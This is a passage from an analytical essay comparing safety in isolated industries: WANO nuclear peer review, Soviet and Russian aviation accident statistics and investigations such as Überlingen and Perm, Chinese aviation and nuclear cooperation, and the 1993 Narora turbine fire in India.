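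Nuclear Engineering International reported that other members frankly discussed their failures at a WANO meeting in Berlin that year. At Philippsburg in Germany, 17 years of successful operation had left staff unaware of how others in the industry worked, for example that most plants checked each safety system before going on with a start-up. At Davis-Besse, boric acid deposits on the reactor lid had turned rust-coloured by the end of the 1990s. Staff went from changing the filters in the radiation monitors monthly to changing them daily, and somebody found an explanation each time. Experience elsewhere had shown for years that reactors of this design could crack there.

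Sig Berg, WANO's managing director, said the "most deadly" feature that such events shared was a belief in one's own good performance, which in some cases led plants to isolate themselves. Engineers at Davis-Besse could travel and read freely, and colleagues from other plants had come to learn from them, but they had stopped learning from their visitors. The drift explanation therefore needs a qualification, since people can stay in contact with others and no longer benefit from it.

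Peer review can also identify a problem without getting it fixed quickly. In July 2001 WANO reviewed the headquarters of British Energy, which produced about a fifth of Britain's electricity, and found that "just about everything" needed improvement. When the reviewers returned in June 2003, the firm had new procedures, but one of its directors called progress "unacceptably slow". The company was close to insolvency at the time, and advice from colleagues could not make up for that.

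### What changed after Fukushima

Fukushima was a more serious failure. WANO had reviewed every plant in the world, including Fukushima Daiichi, by the end of 2009. But its reviewers looked at how people ran a plant and generally left its design and site to others. In March 2011, the height of the sea wall and the position of the emergency generators mattered more than anything a reviewer would normally have seen in the control room.

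According to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, WANO said the Fukushima accident was not its failure, but admitted gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, stored fuel and, to some extent, design. Full reviews in 2003 had already covered emergency preparedness, so adding a subject to the reviews was perhaps not enough. Laurent Stricker, then WANO's chairman, had been blunter in April 2011, when he said the industry had been overconfident and had not applied the lessons of earlier accidents to reactor design, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011).

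WANO could at least organise a quick worldwide response, which nobody could have done in 1986. Six days after the tsunami it sent its members a report recommending checks, and within two months every other nuclear plant in the world had replied in detail.

In October 2011, WANO's members met in Shenzhen, China, and approved reforms that 14 senior utility executives had drafted. Peer reviews would take place every four years rather than every six, with a follow-up halfway through. WANO would also review company headquarters, since decisions there affect money, staffing and the time available for repairs. It planned to increase its staff from 170 to nearly 400 to do this work. It opened an office in Hong Kong to review new plants, mostly in China, before they started up.

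New reactors were worth visiting early because a crew that has spent years building a plant needs different habits to run it. Some serious accidents had also happened soon after a reactor entered service. In *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety*, Stricker (2012) listed accidents after three months of commercial operation at Three Mile Island, two years at Chernobyl, and only a few days at Greifswald in East Germany.

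WANO's review teams now read about a plant's design before they arrive and check whether staff look after the features on which safety depends. But they do not evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). Prozesky told Nuclear Engineering International that WANO would now have a better chance of noticing a problem like the one at Fukushima. He probably could not have claimed more, because reviewers who know that a sea wall is important still do not judge whether it is high enough.

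The RBMK would have been a difficult case even for the reformed WANO. Reviewers could have found that operators at Chernobyl did not understand why the reactivity margin mattered. But the fault in the control rods was outside their remit, because the design institute was not an operator. They would have learned of the fault only if the ministry had released a report by the physicists who found it in 1983.

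WANO also has little power over a member that ignores it. INPO can affect a plant's insurance premiums, and it works within one country under one regulator. WANO can send follow-up teams, write special reports and, as a last step, confront the company's board. Expelling the member would punish it, but would also cut its staff off from visits and warnings, the isolation WANO was created to end. Prozesky called the membership of every commercial operator one of WANO's greatest achievements, and an organisation that values complete membership so highly cannot easily threaten to expel anyone. In 2012 the three governors from WANO's Moscow centre came from Russian, Finnish and Ukrainian companies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 put that arrangement under severe strain.

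## Soviet and Russian civil aviation, 1945 to 2021

Airliners have crashed often enough that countries can be compared by their accident rates, whereas serious reactor accidents are too rare for this. Soviet engineers also developed airliners in almost as much isolation as they developed reactors.

The Soviet state had its own aircraft designers, factories, safety rules and airline. *Breaking Up Aeroflot* (Dempsey, 2022), a thesis on the industry's collapse after 1991, describes how Aeroflot carried every paying passenger, owned every civilian aircraft and ran every airport and control tower. The airline also sprayed crops, fought forest fires, surveyed fish and flew patients to hospital. The Minister of Civil Aviation was in effect its head. Like the weapons ministry that designed the RBMK, the aviation ministry largely supervised its own work.

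Both sides of the Cold War contributed to the separation. Nicklin (2009) argues in *The Skies that Bind* that Moscow encouraged its allies to keep their distance from Western aviation. The United States, as part of its containment policy, restricted those allies' access to Western aircraft, spare parts and airspace, partly because American officials feared that Soviet engineers would copy whatever they could buy. One result was that East European airlines became a captive market for Soviet aircraft.

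The separation was never complete. In 1949 the British quietly let Poland's airline fly over West Germany in return for permission to send a courier flight to Warsaw twice a week. From 1955 communist governments began to sign air agreements with Western ones. Nicklin quotes a historian who thought the Soviet Union had been waiting until its aircraft could compete. The Tupolev Tu-104 entered service in 1956 and for two years was the only jet airliner in the world flying regular passenger services.

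### Which design differences came from isolation

Soviet airliners looked different from Western ones mostly because they were designed for different uses. Dempsey explains the main features, but the last column of the table below is a judgement.

| Soviet practice | Main reason | Would open borders have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engines on the tail or under high wings, extra wheels, heavy structure | Short, rough or unpaved runways, where engines could suck in stones | Probably not |
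| Engines that burned a lot of fuel | The state subsidised fuel | Perhaps, if Western airlines had been customers |
| Very few large long-range jets | Most passengers flew within the country, and few cities were more than 4,000 kilometres from Moscow | Probably not |
| Parts with short fixed lifetimes | Engineers could not predict well how long parts would last | Probably |
| Four people in the cockpit | Soviet research preferred a larger crew to more automation | Perhaps |
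| An attitude indicator on which the aeroplane symbol moves | Convention | Probably |

Canada is a check on the first row. Canadian engineers had close contact with American ones, but they also built rugged, high-winged aircraft for northern airstrips. Boeing sold a kit to protect the 737's engines on gravel runways. Engineers designing for gravel arrived at similar solutions, as the convergence explanation predicts.

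Military needs shaped the aircraft too. The Tu-104 was a bomber adapted to carry passengers, and the three big design bureaus gave military orders priority. Dempsey says that military technology was strictly confidential and seldom reached airliners, which contradicts Kapitza's view that aircraft builders shared it. They may be describing different technologies, because a bomber's airframe could be reused for an airliner while its electronics stayed secret.

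Isolation more plausibly affected how well Soviet engineers could predict how long parts would last, since Western engineers had learned a great deal from one another's accidents. But investigators published the most famous of these lessons, which was that two British Comet airliners broke up in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked the fuselage. In 1972 fatigue cracks destroyed the wing of an Antonov An-10 near Kharkov, killing 122 people, and Aeroflot then withdrew the type. Western engineers' contact with one another did not prevent all such accidents either. In 1977 a British-operated Boeing 707 lost part of its tail to fatigue in Zambia.

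Like the RBMK control room, the larger crew reflects a design philosophy that relies on skilled operators. This reliance was easier to justify in aviation. Few Soviet airports had landing aids that met international standards, so crews had to navigate their own descent in bad weather, and pilots trained for four years when Western beginners typically trained for a few months. Western pilots' unions also defended three-person cockpits, until an American presidential task force accepted two-person crews in 1981. The two communities were debating much the same question, but the Soviet side reached a different answer.

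### What joining ICAO changed

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for governments on matters such as navigation, pilots' licences and accident investigation. Governments planned it at a conference in Chicago in 1944. Moscow recalled its delegates while they were on their way, officially because Switzerland, Spain and Portugal were attending. Nicklin reports that another historian suspects the Soviet leadership expected the Americans to dominate ICAO. Brisson (2011), in *Civil Aviation Safety in Russia*, adds that Moscow saw international treaties of this kind as interference in its own affairs.

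Among the Soviet Union's allies, Czechoslovakia and Poland were founding members of ICAO and remained in it under communist rule, while Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary joined between 1965 and 1969. The Soviet Union joined on 14 November 1970. By then hijackings had become a serious problem for Aeroflot, and the need for international help outweighed the cost of replacing equipment to meet ICAO standards.

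The Soviet bloc's technical practices stayed close to those used elsewhere. In 1948 the American embassy in Prague found only a few differences between the bloc's practices and ICAO's. In the 1970s the bloc's air traffic control systems were nearly the same as those elsewhere, though often older. Nicklin argues that this is because much of aviation is too practical for ideology to affect. There was also a commercial reason, since crews on international flights had to be able to talk to foreign controllers.

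ICAO membership made air agreements simpler, because governments no longer had to write matters such as radio frequencies into each one. It also gave the Soviet Union duties towards foreigners when their aircraft crashed on its territory. But twenty years after the country joined, Soviet flight rules still differed from international ones. In *The Importance of Training In Aviation's Future* (Prikodchenko, 1990), Aeroflot's deputy head of flight operations described how captains qualified for international routes. They went back to being copilots for 450 flying hours, partly to learn these differences, and spent 620 hours in class, 450 of them on English. Most Aeroflot pilots never needed this training.

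ICAO also could not make a government cooperate. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and all 269 people on board died. The Soviet Union first denied any part in the loss and then refused to join ICAO's investigation. Soviet divers had secretly recovered the flight recorders, but Russia did not give ICAO the tapes until January 1993, for a second inquiry.

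### Who investigated accidents, and who could read the findings

For most of the Soviet period, the government kept the details of domestic accidents secret. Newspapers usually reported a crash only if foreigners or well-known people had died in it. This changed with Gorbachev's policy of openness. In 1987 the Council of Ministers set up a flight safety commission, separate from the aviation ministry, to investigate accidents to larger aircraft. The commission described its methods in *Accident and Incident Investigation In Soviet Practice* (1992), which the Flight Safety Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, published for an international readership.

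Under the reformed rules of 1990, investigators normally had 30 days, though senior officials could allow more time for special tests. One group examined the crew and air traffic control, a second the aircraft and its maintenance, and a third the rescue, the loading and the victims' claims. If the aircraft was foreign, the commission sent a draft to the countries taking part and gave them 60 days to comment. The final report then went to the countries where the aircraft was registered and built, and to others that had taken part or helped. The chief investigator decided, with other organisations, what to tell the public, so passengers still had no right to read the report.

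Soviet definitions also made accident totals hard to compare with foreign ones. Under Soviet rules, injuries made an event an accident only if someone died, whereas ICAO also counted serious injuries. The Soviet rules normally left out people hurt on the ground. Until 1989, many serious events were classed as "emergency events" rather than accidents. A new manual then merged the two categories. These choices affect counts of fatal accidents less, so those counts are the better basis for comparison.

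The commission was frank about its problems with investigating incidents, the smaller events that may be precursors of accidents. Its rules listed 30 types that airline units had to investigate, and there were several thousand cases a year. The commission had too few staff to investigate these itself, so the units investigated themselves, which it called "an obvious departure from the principle of impartiality". It also found it hard to persuade units to look closely at their own mistakes. In response, it required the manufacturer or repair plant to take part when equipment had failed, and planned for independent regional investigators.

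Soviet practice was ahead in one respect, the routine checking of flight recordings. Kofman (1991), in *Use of Flight Data Recorders To Prevent Accidents in the U.S.S.R*, described more than 200 centres that checked recordings even when nothing had gone wrong. They analysed every flight by two types of airliner, the Il-86 and the Yak-42. Over ten years, the share of cases in which crews departed from correct flying technique fell from 17 to 3.3 per cent. Kofman worked for the commission and had reason to present the programme well, and pilots who know which errors the computer detects may simply learn to avoid those. But in the same journal that year, Thomas Duke, formerly of the American accident investigation board, published proposals for American airlines that included routine, non-punitive monitoring of flight recorders (Flight Safety Foundation, 1991). He also complained of a "conspiracy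 of silence" among American pilots who feared that the regulator would punish them for admitting mistakes.

American and Russian reviewers who examined the Russian industry in 1994 praised this work too. By then analysts used the recordings to study crews' technique without assigning blame, and the reviewers suggested that other countries consider adopting this practice, which isolated engineers had developed.

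### Comparing the safety records

Aeroflot ranks near the top of any list of airlines by deaths, but it was by far the largest airline in the world. It carried more than 100 million passengers a year at its height, while other countries divided the same work among many airlines. The Flight Safety Foundation published rates for large aircraft on scheduled passenger services, beginning in 1971.

| | 1971–75 | 1976–80 | 1981–85 | 1986–90 |
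|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours** | | | | |
| Soviet Union | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| United States | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Other ICAO members, including the United States | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| **Deaths per million boardings** | | | | |
| Soviet Union | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| United States | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Other ICAO members, including the United States | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

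The Soviet record was clearly worse than the American one, both in fatal accidents per flight hour and in passenger deaths per boarding. Soviet airliners had no more fatal accidents per hour than other countries' airliners in the 1970s, and fewer in the 1980s, but until the late 1980s a Soviet passenger was two to three times as likely to die per boarding. Long domestic flights could explain part of this gap, since each boarding meant more hours in the air, and Soviet crashes may also have killed more of the people on board. The world average is an easier standard than the American one because it includes many poor countries with old fleets.

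These rates also allow a rough estimate of losses by decade. At a constant 100 million passengers a year:

- 1971 to 1980: an average of 3.9 deaths per million gives about 3,900 deaths.
- 1981 to 1990: an average of 1.65 gives about 1,650.

The first figure is probably too high and the second too low, because traffic was growing. At American rates, an airline of the same size would have lost about 950 people in the first decade and 450 in the second. So Aeroflot's size explains part of its death toll, and worse safety explains the rest.

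Raw totals also mix different kinds of flying. Of the 778 people who died in Soviet civil aviation between 1986 and 1990, 419 were on large aeroplanes in passenger service, 210 were in helicopters, and others were in cargo aircraft and light aeroplanes.

A small check on the reliability of Soviet figures is possible for 1990, because the March 1991 *Flight Safety Digest* printed the commission's list of that year's accidents to turbine aircraft, with causes. The list includes 96 deaths, while the official total for large aircraft is 86. The difference is the ten crew members of an Il-76 cargo aircraft hit by a Stinger missile, whom the statisticians evidently left out because they did not die in an accident. The causes listed include failings by crews, controllers and manufacturers, which would be strange in a document meant only to protect the industry.

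Dempsey gives a much higher Soviet rate for 1986 to 1990, 2.2 deaths per million passengers, which is hard to reconcile with the official count. Aeroflot carried roughly 600 million people in those five years, so even with helicopters included, the 778 deaths come to only about 1.3 per million. If the official count is right, Soviet flying was safer in those years than Dempsey thinks, and safety declined more steeply afterward.

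### The dangerous years after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, Aeroflot's regional divisions became separate companies, and other people bought a few old aircraft and started their own airlines. Russians founded more than 500 airlines between 1990 and 1997, and 71 of them carried 98 per cent of the traffic. Passenger numbers fell from 128 million in 1991 to 15 million in 1998, though the 1991 figure probably covers the whole Soviet Union.

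Dempsey calculated that by 2006 the death rate had risen back to its level of the early 1970s. In the worst years, 2001 and 2006, about one in every 100,000 people who boarded a Russian airliner died. A single crash can distort a year's rate, since with 15 million passengers, one that kills 150 people adds ten deaths per million. But Dempsey averaged the figures over five years, and the rise lasted more than a decade, while the American rate kept falling except for a small rise around the attacks of September 2001.

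Russian aviation had more foreign contact in 1995 than ever before but was less safe, which counts against the view that isolation was the main danger. The system of supervision had collapsed. Soviet rules assumed that everyone answered to the minister, so they did not guard against owners who saved money by taking risks. By 1994 the regulator had a third of the inspectors it needed. Between 1990 and 2010, crews flew working aircraft into the ground in 58 notable crashes. In 34 of them, the crew had descended in worse visibility than the rules allowed. Airlines now had to pay for diversions to other airports, a cost the Soviet state would once have covered.

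Nuclear plants went through the same economic collapse without a comparable run of accidents, perhaps partly because new companies could not start up with second-hand reactors as they could with second-hand aircraft. Foreign money for repairs probably helped as well.

In March 1994, an Aeroflot Airbus A310 crashed in Siberia, killing all 75 people on board and drawing foreign attention. The captain had let his 15-year-old son sit at the controls, and the boy's pressure on the control column disconnected part of the autopilot. The A310 indicated this only with a light. The crew had flown Soviet aircraft that sounded a warning when this happened, and they apparently did not notice the light.

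Russia's transport ministry had already planned a safety review, and now took the unprecedented step of inviting the American regulator to join it. Duffy reported in Flight International that a team of 33 Russians and 23 Americans visited ten cities. They concluded that Russia "currently minimally meets" ICAO's standards for supervising safety and had no clear lines of authority. Inspectors then withdrew, suspended or refused to renew about 100 of the country's nearly 470 airline licences, and grounded about 100 aircraft.

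The reviewers found little truth in widespread reports of overloaded aircraft. Dempsey thinks overloading was common and describes an An-26 that crashed in Armenia in 1993 with 25 unauthorised passengers and more than two tonnes of excess weight. Airlines may have followed the rules more closely during the review, but a few terrible cases do not prove that overloading was common.

In December 1991 Russia and most of the other former Soviet republics set up a shared body, the Interstate Aviation Committee (IAC), to write rules, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Its chairman told TASS (2024) that the new countries had urgently needed regulations that met ICAO standards, and that the committee had since investigated more than 900 accidents. Unlike its Soviet predecessors, the IAC published many of its reports, and some were sharply critical. After a Boeing 737 crashed at Kazan in 2013,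 the IAC found that the centre where both pilots had trained had apparently not failed anyone in three years.

This arrangement had a weakness, because a body that certifies an aircraft and then investigates its crash may have to criticise its own decision. In 2015 the Russian government transferred certification to its own aviation agency and left the IAC to investigate crashes.

Foreign standards reached Russia by several routes. ICAO began compulsory audits of governments' safety supervision in 1999, and the airline industry later added its own audits. Leasing probably had a more direct effect. Russian airlines registered most of their Western aircraft in Bermuda or Ireland to avoid import duties, and had to maintain them to Western rules in workshops approved by European authorities. Sanctions ended this arrangement in 2022. Western regulators also examined new Russian designs, and the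 Sukhoi Superjet, a regional airliner with many Western parts, received its European certificate in 2012.

Russian airlines had received only 54 Western aircraft by 1999, though forecasters had expected them to need 1,400 by 2000. Most arrived after the economy recovered. By Dempsey's figures, the death rate fell below its late Soviet level between 2011 and 2015, but if he has overstated that level, the rate fell below it later. By 2020 the Russian and American rates were close.

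### A collision between two rules

The arrival of Western equipment also led to accidents that neither community would have had by itself. The differences between their conventions did little harm while each community consistently followed its own. They became dangerous when one person had to use both sets of conventions, or when two crews expected different things of each other.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on converging courses at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for that airspace was working two screens alone while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and part of his collision warning system.

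Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two such units detect a likely collision, they exchange signals and choose opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The sequence was:

1. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
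3. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended.
4. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the crew went on following the controller, who repeated his instruction.
5. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, and all 71 people on board died, most of them children on their way to a holiday in Spain.

Dempsey attributes the crew's choice to Russian rules that treated TCAS as advice, and says the officials who wrote those rules were used to Soviet controllers having absolute authority. The German investigators' 2004 report partly supports this. The Tupolev's operating manual described obeying air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so Russian pilots had less experience with it.

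The investigators gave two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS order. As underlying causes, they found that the Swiss company had for years tolerated having only one controller working at night, and that the rules on TCAS, including ICAO's own, were incomplete and partly contradictory. They did not name Soviet habits as the cause. Russia's representatives objected that the controller had misled the crew by giving them the wrong position for the other aircraft.

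An earlier near-collision casts doubt on a purely Soviet explanation of the Überlingen collision. In January 2001 the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 also obeyed a controller's order to descend when TCAS was telling them to climb. They narrowly missed another Japan Airlines aircraft, and the violent manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japanese pilots had decades of close contact with American aviation. Any crew would have found the conflicting instructions hard to handle, and vague international rules made it harder. After Überlingen, ICAO stated clearly that pilots must not manoeuvre against TCAS instructions.

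### The attitude indicator

In cloud or at night, a pilot cannot reliably feel whether the aircraft is level and depends on the attitude indicator. Western indicators keep the aeroplane symbol still and tilt the horizon behind it, which matches the view through the windscreen. Soviet indicators kept the horizon level and tilted the aeroplane symbol, which matches the view of someone flying behind the aircraft. Pilots can use either design once they are used to it.

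A pilot who reads one as if it were the other may turn the wrong way. Suppose an aircraft with a Western instrument banks 20 degrees to the left:

1. The horizon line on the instrument tilts 20 degrees to the right.
2. A pilot with Soviet habits may take the moving line for his own wings, and believe that he is banking to the right.
3. To correct this he rolls 20 degrees to the left.
4. The aircraft is now banking 40 degrees to the left, and the line has tilted to 40 degrees, so the error seems to have doubled.
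5. If he trusts his reading, he rolls further left.

Investigators discussed this confusion after two crashes. On 10 January 2000 Crossair flight 498, a Saab 340 with ten people on board, crashed about two minutes after it left Zurich. The departure route required a left turn, but the aircraft banked right and entered a spiral dive. Its Moldovan captain had learned to fly on Soviet aircraft.

The Swiss investigators concluded that the captain had almost certainly lost his sense of orientation. They also blamed his decision to fly by hand in cloud during a busy climb, the copilot's incomplete entry in the navigation computer, and the copilot's weak attempts to correct the dive. They listed as a contributing factor that the captain, under stress, had reverted to a way of reacting to the instrument that he had learned earlier. They added that a sedative had possibly affected his judgement and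 that Crossair had not systematically introduced him to Western systems.

On 14 September 2008 Aeroflot-Nord flight 821, a Boeing 737, crashed near Perm in the Urals and killed all 88 people on board. One engine had been giving more thrust than the other for some time, and the airline had not fixed the fault. The crew were flying the approach without the autopilot, at night and in cloud. The aircraft rolled left, and the captain, who had taken over from the copilot, rolled it further left until it turned over and dived.

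Dempsey writes that the captain was too drunk to remember that the instrument worked the other way round. The IAC's investigators were more careful, giving the immediate cause as the crew's loss of orientation, especially the captain's. They found that poor flying skills, poor teamwork and a lack of practice in recovering from unusual positions with a Western-type indicator had contributed. This indicator differed from those on the Tu-134 and An-2, which the crew had flown before. The investigators confirmed that the captain had alcohol in his body and that his working hours had broken the rules and had probably tired him. They traced the crew's lack of skill to the airline's management of its Boeing 737s.

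Neither crash shows how much the instrument alone contributed, because each captain may have been impaired and each airline had prepared its crew badly. Pilots with no Soviet training also become disoriented in cloud and sometimes roll the wrong way. A fair test would compare pilots who had converted from Soviet types with pilots who had only used Western ones, counting how often each group first rolled the wrong way in a simulator. Two crashes among the many pilots who changed over suggest that most adapted, at least when they were sober, rested and had time to think.

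Pilots converting to new aircraft also had to change how they worked with their crew. In July 2006 an Airbus A310 of S7 Airlines ran off the runway at Irkutsk, and 125 people died. One of its thrust reversers was out of use, and while operating the other the captain accidentally pushed an engine lever forward, and the aircraft sped up. The crew had previously flown Tu-154s, on which a flight engineer watched the engines. The IAC thought their training had not taught them how two people should divide the work that four used to do.

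Newer Russian airliners have two-person cockpits and the Western type of attitude indicator. Pilots who learn on them will not have habits from Soviet aircraft to revert to, so this danger should shrink as pilots trained on those aircraft retire.

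## China and India as comparison cases

Flying in Russia became more dangerous in the 1990s, when Russian airlines had more foreign contact than ever before. Chinese airlines adopted foreign aircraft and rules in the same years, and flying in China became much safer. China's engineers had close foreign contact under an authoritarian government. India's nuclear engineers worked in a democracy but under a trade ban from 1974, when India set off a nuclear explosion, until 2008.

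China imported Soviet aircraft as well as Western ones. The deadliest air crash in mainland China happened near Xi'an on 6 June 1994, when a Tupolev Tu-154 broke up and killed all 160 people on board. Maintenance staff had swapped the connections of two autopilot channels. After another Tu-154 crashed in 1999, China grounded the type. By then its airlines flew mostly Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and its aviation regulator had modelled many rules on American ones.

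China's nuclear industry also bought from abroad. The Daya Bay plant, which opened in 1994, has two French reactors, and a Hong Kong power company owns a quarter of it. After Chernobyl, about a million people in Hong Kong signed a petition against building the plant. Its managers therefore had foreign suppliers and a part-owner whose customers were worried about the plant.

### Reputation collectives and certification clubs

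China's good safety record prompted Jeffrey Ding's research, and he called it a "puzzling finding" when he spoke to Schmidt Sciences. He and his co-author Li offer an explanation in a study that a journal accepted in January 2026. They used interviews and Chinese-language records to examine how international industry associations had affected safety in civil aviation, nuclear power and chemicals.

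They compared two ideas of what such an association does. In a reputation collective, strong members help weak ones to protect a shared reputation, as American power companies did through INPO. Firms join a certification club to prove to customers that they are safer than outsiders, and its badge is worth having only if unsafe firms cannot get it. The two ideas lead to different expectations:

| | Reputation collective | Certification club |
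|---|---|---|
| Which firms get the most attention | The weakest | Those close to meeting the standard |
| What happens to a firm that falls short | The others help it and keep it in | The club refuses or expels it |
| What the public learns | Very little | Which firms have passed |

WANO fits the first column well because its membership is complete and its reviews are private. Between 2016 and 2018 it carried out 29 reviews in China, while the IAEA sent three missions. This suggests that most foreign scrutiny of Chinese plants came from other operators. But WANO's reviews are routine and include new plants, and China was opening several a year, while the IAEA waits for an invitation. The count is therefore a record of visits and doesn't measure how much the plants improved.

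The Chinese operator CNNP, which then had 25 reactors running and eight under construction, wrote in WANO's *Pursue Excellence and Exceed Limits for a Brighter Future* that China's nuclear safety record was "closely related to WANO's support". CNNP is a WANO member and was writing for the association, so it would probably have said this anyway. It also cited 235 reactor-years of safe operation, but American plants had a longer clean record before Three Mile Island.

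The Chinese government wants foreign cooperation on its own terms. *Nuclear Safety in China*, a policy paper that China Daily published, says the country has ratified every international legal agreement on nuclear safety. The paper also defends each country's right to protect "sensitive nuclear safety information".

Foreign partners can still influence safety decisions when they own part of a plant. In 2021 fuel rods leaked in a French-designed reactor at Taishan, in southern China. EDF, the French utility that owns 30 per cent of the plant, said publicly that it would have shut down such a reactor in France. The Chinese majority owner had insisted that the reactor was within its limits, but shut it down about a week after EDF's statement.

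### The airlines' audit

Aviation fits the theory less neatly. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' own body, introduced the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003. An audit works roughly like this:

1. The airline hires an audit firm that IATA has approved.
2. The auditors spend about a week checking the airline against several hundred standards for flying, maintenance, cabin crew, ground handling, cargo, security and management.
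3. The airline has to correct every breach of a compulsory standard before it can pass.
4. IATA lists it on a public register for two years, after which it needs another audit.

Airlines that sold seats on one another's flights had previously inspected each partner separately, and a single shared audit could replace many of these inspections. Chinese airlines wanted such partners, and two of the three largest, Air China and China Southern, joined global alliances in late 2007.

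IATA then made the audit a condition of membership, and 21 airlines that did not meet it, roughly a tenth of its members, left the association. Leaving did not ground them, because governments, not IATA, license airlines. Non-members can also take the audit, so an airline could improve, pass and apply to return.

A public register and the loss of members fit a certification club. IATA also helped airlines in Africa and elsewhere prepare for the audit, as a reputation collective would. The two roles may depend on each other, since weak airlines have more reason to accept help if they could lose their membership by refusing it. WANO rarely threatens to expel members, so it has less leverage.

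Incidents in Chinese aviation fell from 183.3 per million flight hours in 1994 to 28.4 in 2008, a drop of about 85 per cent. IOSA did not exist for the first nine of those 14 years. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the rate fell by the same proportion each year:

- the yearly ratio was (28.4 ÷ 183.3)^(1/14), or about 0.875, a fall of 12.5 per cent a year
- by 2003 the rate was 183.3 × 0.875⁹, or about 55

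On that assumption, more than four-fifths of the fall came before the first audit. The actual decline was surely less smooth, and 1994 was a bad year to start from. But the audit could have caused only part of the improvement. The rest must have come from earlier contact with foreign airlines and manufacturers, newer aircraft or stricter regulation.

### Chemicals and the limits of the Chinese evidence

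Ding and Li found weaker support for their argument in the chemical industry. The industry's international safety programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, after a gas leak from an American-controlled pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Chemical explosions in China killed 173 people at a warehouse in Tianjin in 2015 and 78 at a factory in Xiangshui in 2019.

Reputation probably ties chemical firms together less closely than airlines. Passengers may avoid a country's airlines after a crash, but few people stop buying paint because a solvent factory has exploded. China also has thousands of chemical producers, many of them with no foreign customers or partners. The theory would predict this limit, but so would the institutional explanation, because thousands of small factories are much harder to inspect than a few dozen airlines, and local officials want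 the factories' jobs and taxes.

Other weaknesses affect the whole study. Ding and Li interviewed no Chinese practitioners, so they had to infer from records and outsiders why Chinese managers changed their habits. The Chinese authorities restrict access to incident data, and a falling count of incidents can mean that people are reporting fewer of them. Fatal crashes, which are harder to hide, did become rare. But three years after a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, the regulator had still not published a full report.

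Ding and Li also chose cases in which safety had improved, which makes it hard to tell whether the associations caused the improvement. Russia in the 1990s would be a useful additional case, because Russian airlines became more dangerous even though Aeroflot already belonged to IATA. Russia's regulator was too weak to stop this, while China's could cut an airline's flights or refuse it new routes after a serious incident. Foreign advice probably helps more where a domestic authority can make firms follow it. China's record is evidence against the claim that authoritarian government by itself produces Soviet-style accidents, but it does not show that industry associations can replace a regulator.

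### Punishing silence

China made hiding a mistake cost more than making one, and a short calculation shows when that is enough to get people to report. Suppose a pilot faces a penalty *F* for a mistake he reports. If he keeps quiet, he faces *F* plus an extra penalty *S*, but only with probability *p*, the chance that somebody finds out. Reporting costs him less when

*p*(*F* + *S*) > *F*, which rearranges to *S* > *F*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

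If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the extra penalty has to be more than nine times the original one. If the chance is three in four, the extra penalty only has to be more than a third of the original. The Chinese method therefore needs a good way of catching people. From the late 1990s the regulator required airlines to fit recorders whose data they could check after ordinary flights, much as Soviet analysts had done.

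The method should work worse for mistakes that leave no trace. A mechanic who notices just before fitting the wrong part can safely say nothing. An American-style promise not to punish works even for these mistakes, as long as the person reporting believes it. Ding's finding that Chinese reporting became as rigorous as American reporting is most convincing for errors that a recorder can detect.

### The fire at Narora

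Khandwe (2025) writes in *India's Quest for Civil Nuclear Innovations* that India's nuclear industry was "forced to develop in isolation" after 1974. Narora, in northern India, had the first 220-megawatt reactors that Indian engineers had designed themselves. The earlier stations were largely based on American and Canadian units, according to *PHWR Based Nuclear Power Projects* by India's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB). Narora's turbines were a British design built by the Indian firm Bharat Heavy Electricals (BHEL).

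On 31 March 1993 the plant came closer to a catastrophe than any other in India. The sequence comes mainly from AERB's *Safety Review of Operating Nuclear Facilities* and Ramana and Kumar (2010), in *Safety First?*, a critical study of Indian nuclear plants:

1. At about 3.30 a.m. two blades in the last row of Unit 1's turbine broke at the root. The unbalanced shaft shook itself apart.
2. Hydrogen, which cooled the generator, escaped and caught fire, and leaking oil spread the flames.
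3. The operators shut the reactor down within a minute.
4. The fire spread along the cables. About seven minutes after the blades broke, the unit lost all its electricity. The grid, the diesel generators and the batteries could still supply power, but the cables that carried it had burned.
5. Smoke came through the ventilation system and drove the operators out of the control room. They could not use the emergency control room either, because its instruments no longer worked.

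The blackout lasted 17 hours. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, so the operators used diesel fire pumps to send water to the steam generators. The water around the fuel carried heat to the steam generators by natural circulation, without pumps. Some staff climbed to the top of the building with battery lamps and opened valves by hand to release boron, which absorbs neutrons, in case the chain reaction restarted. Two of the fire pumps stopped almost four hours into the accident, and a third was out of service for maintenance.

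No radioactive material escaped. The Indian authorities rated the accident at level 3 on the international scale, where Chernobyl is rated 7, the highest level. In their explanation, which the Laka Foundation reproduces, they said the safety systems had been adequate but the operators had lost many of their instruments.

### Did the warning reach the plant?

The British turbine designer, GEC, had already found cracks in similar blades elsewhere. Everyone agrees that India knew about them, but accounts differ on what the warning contained.

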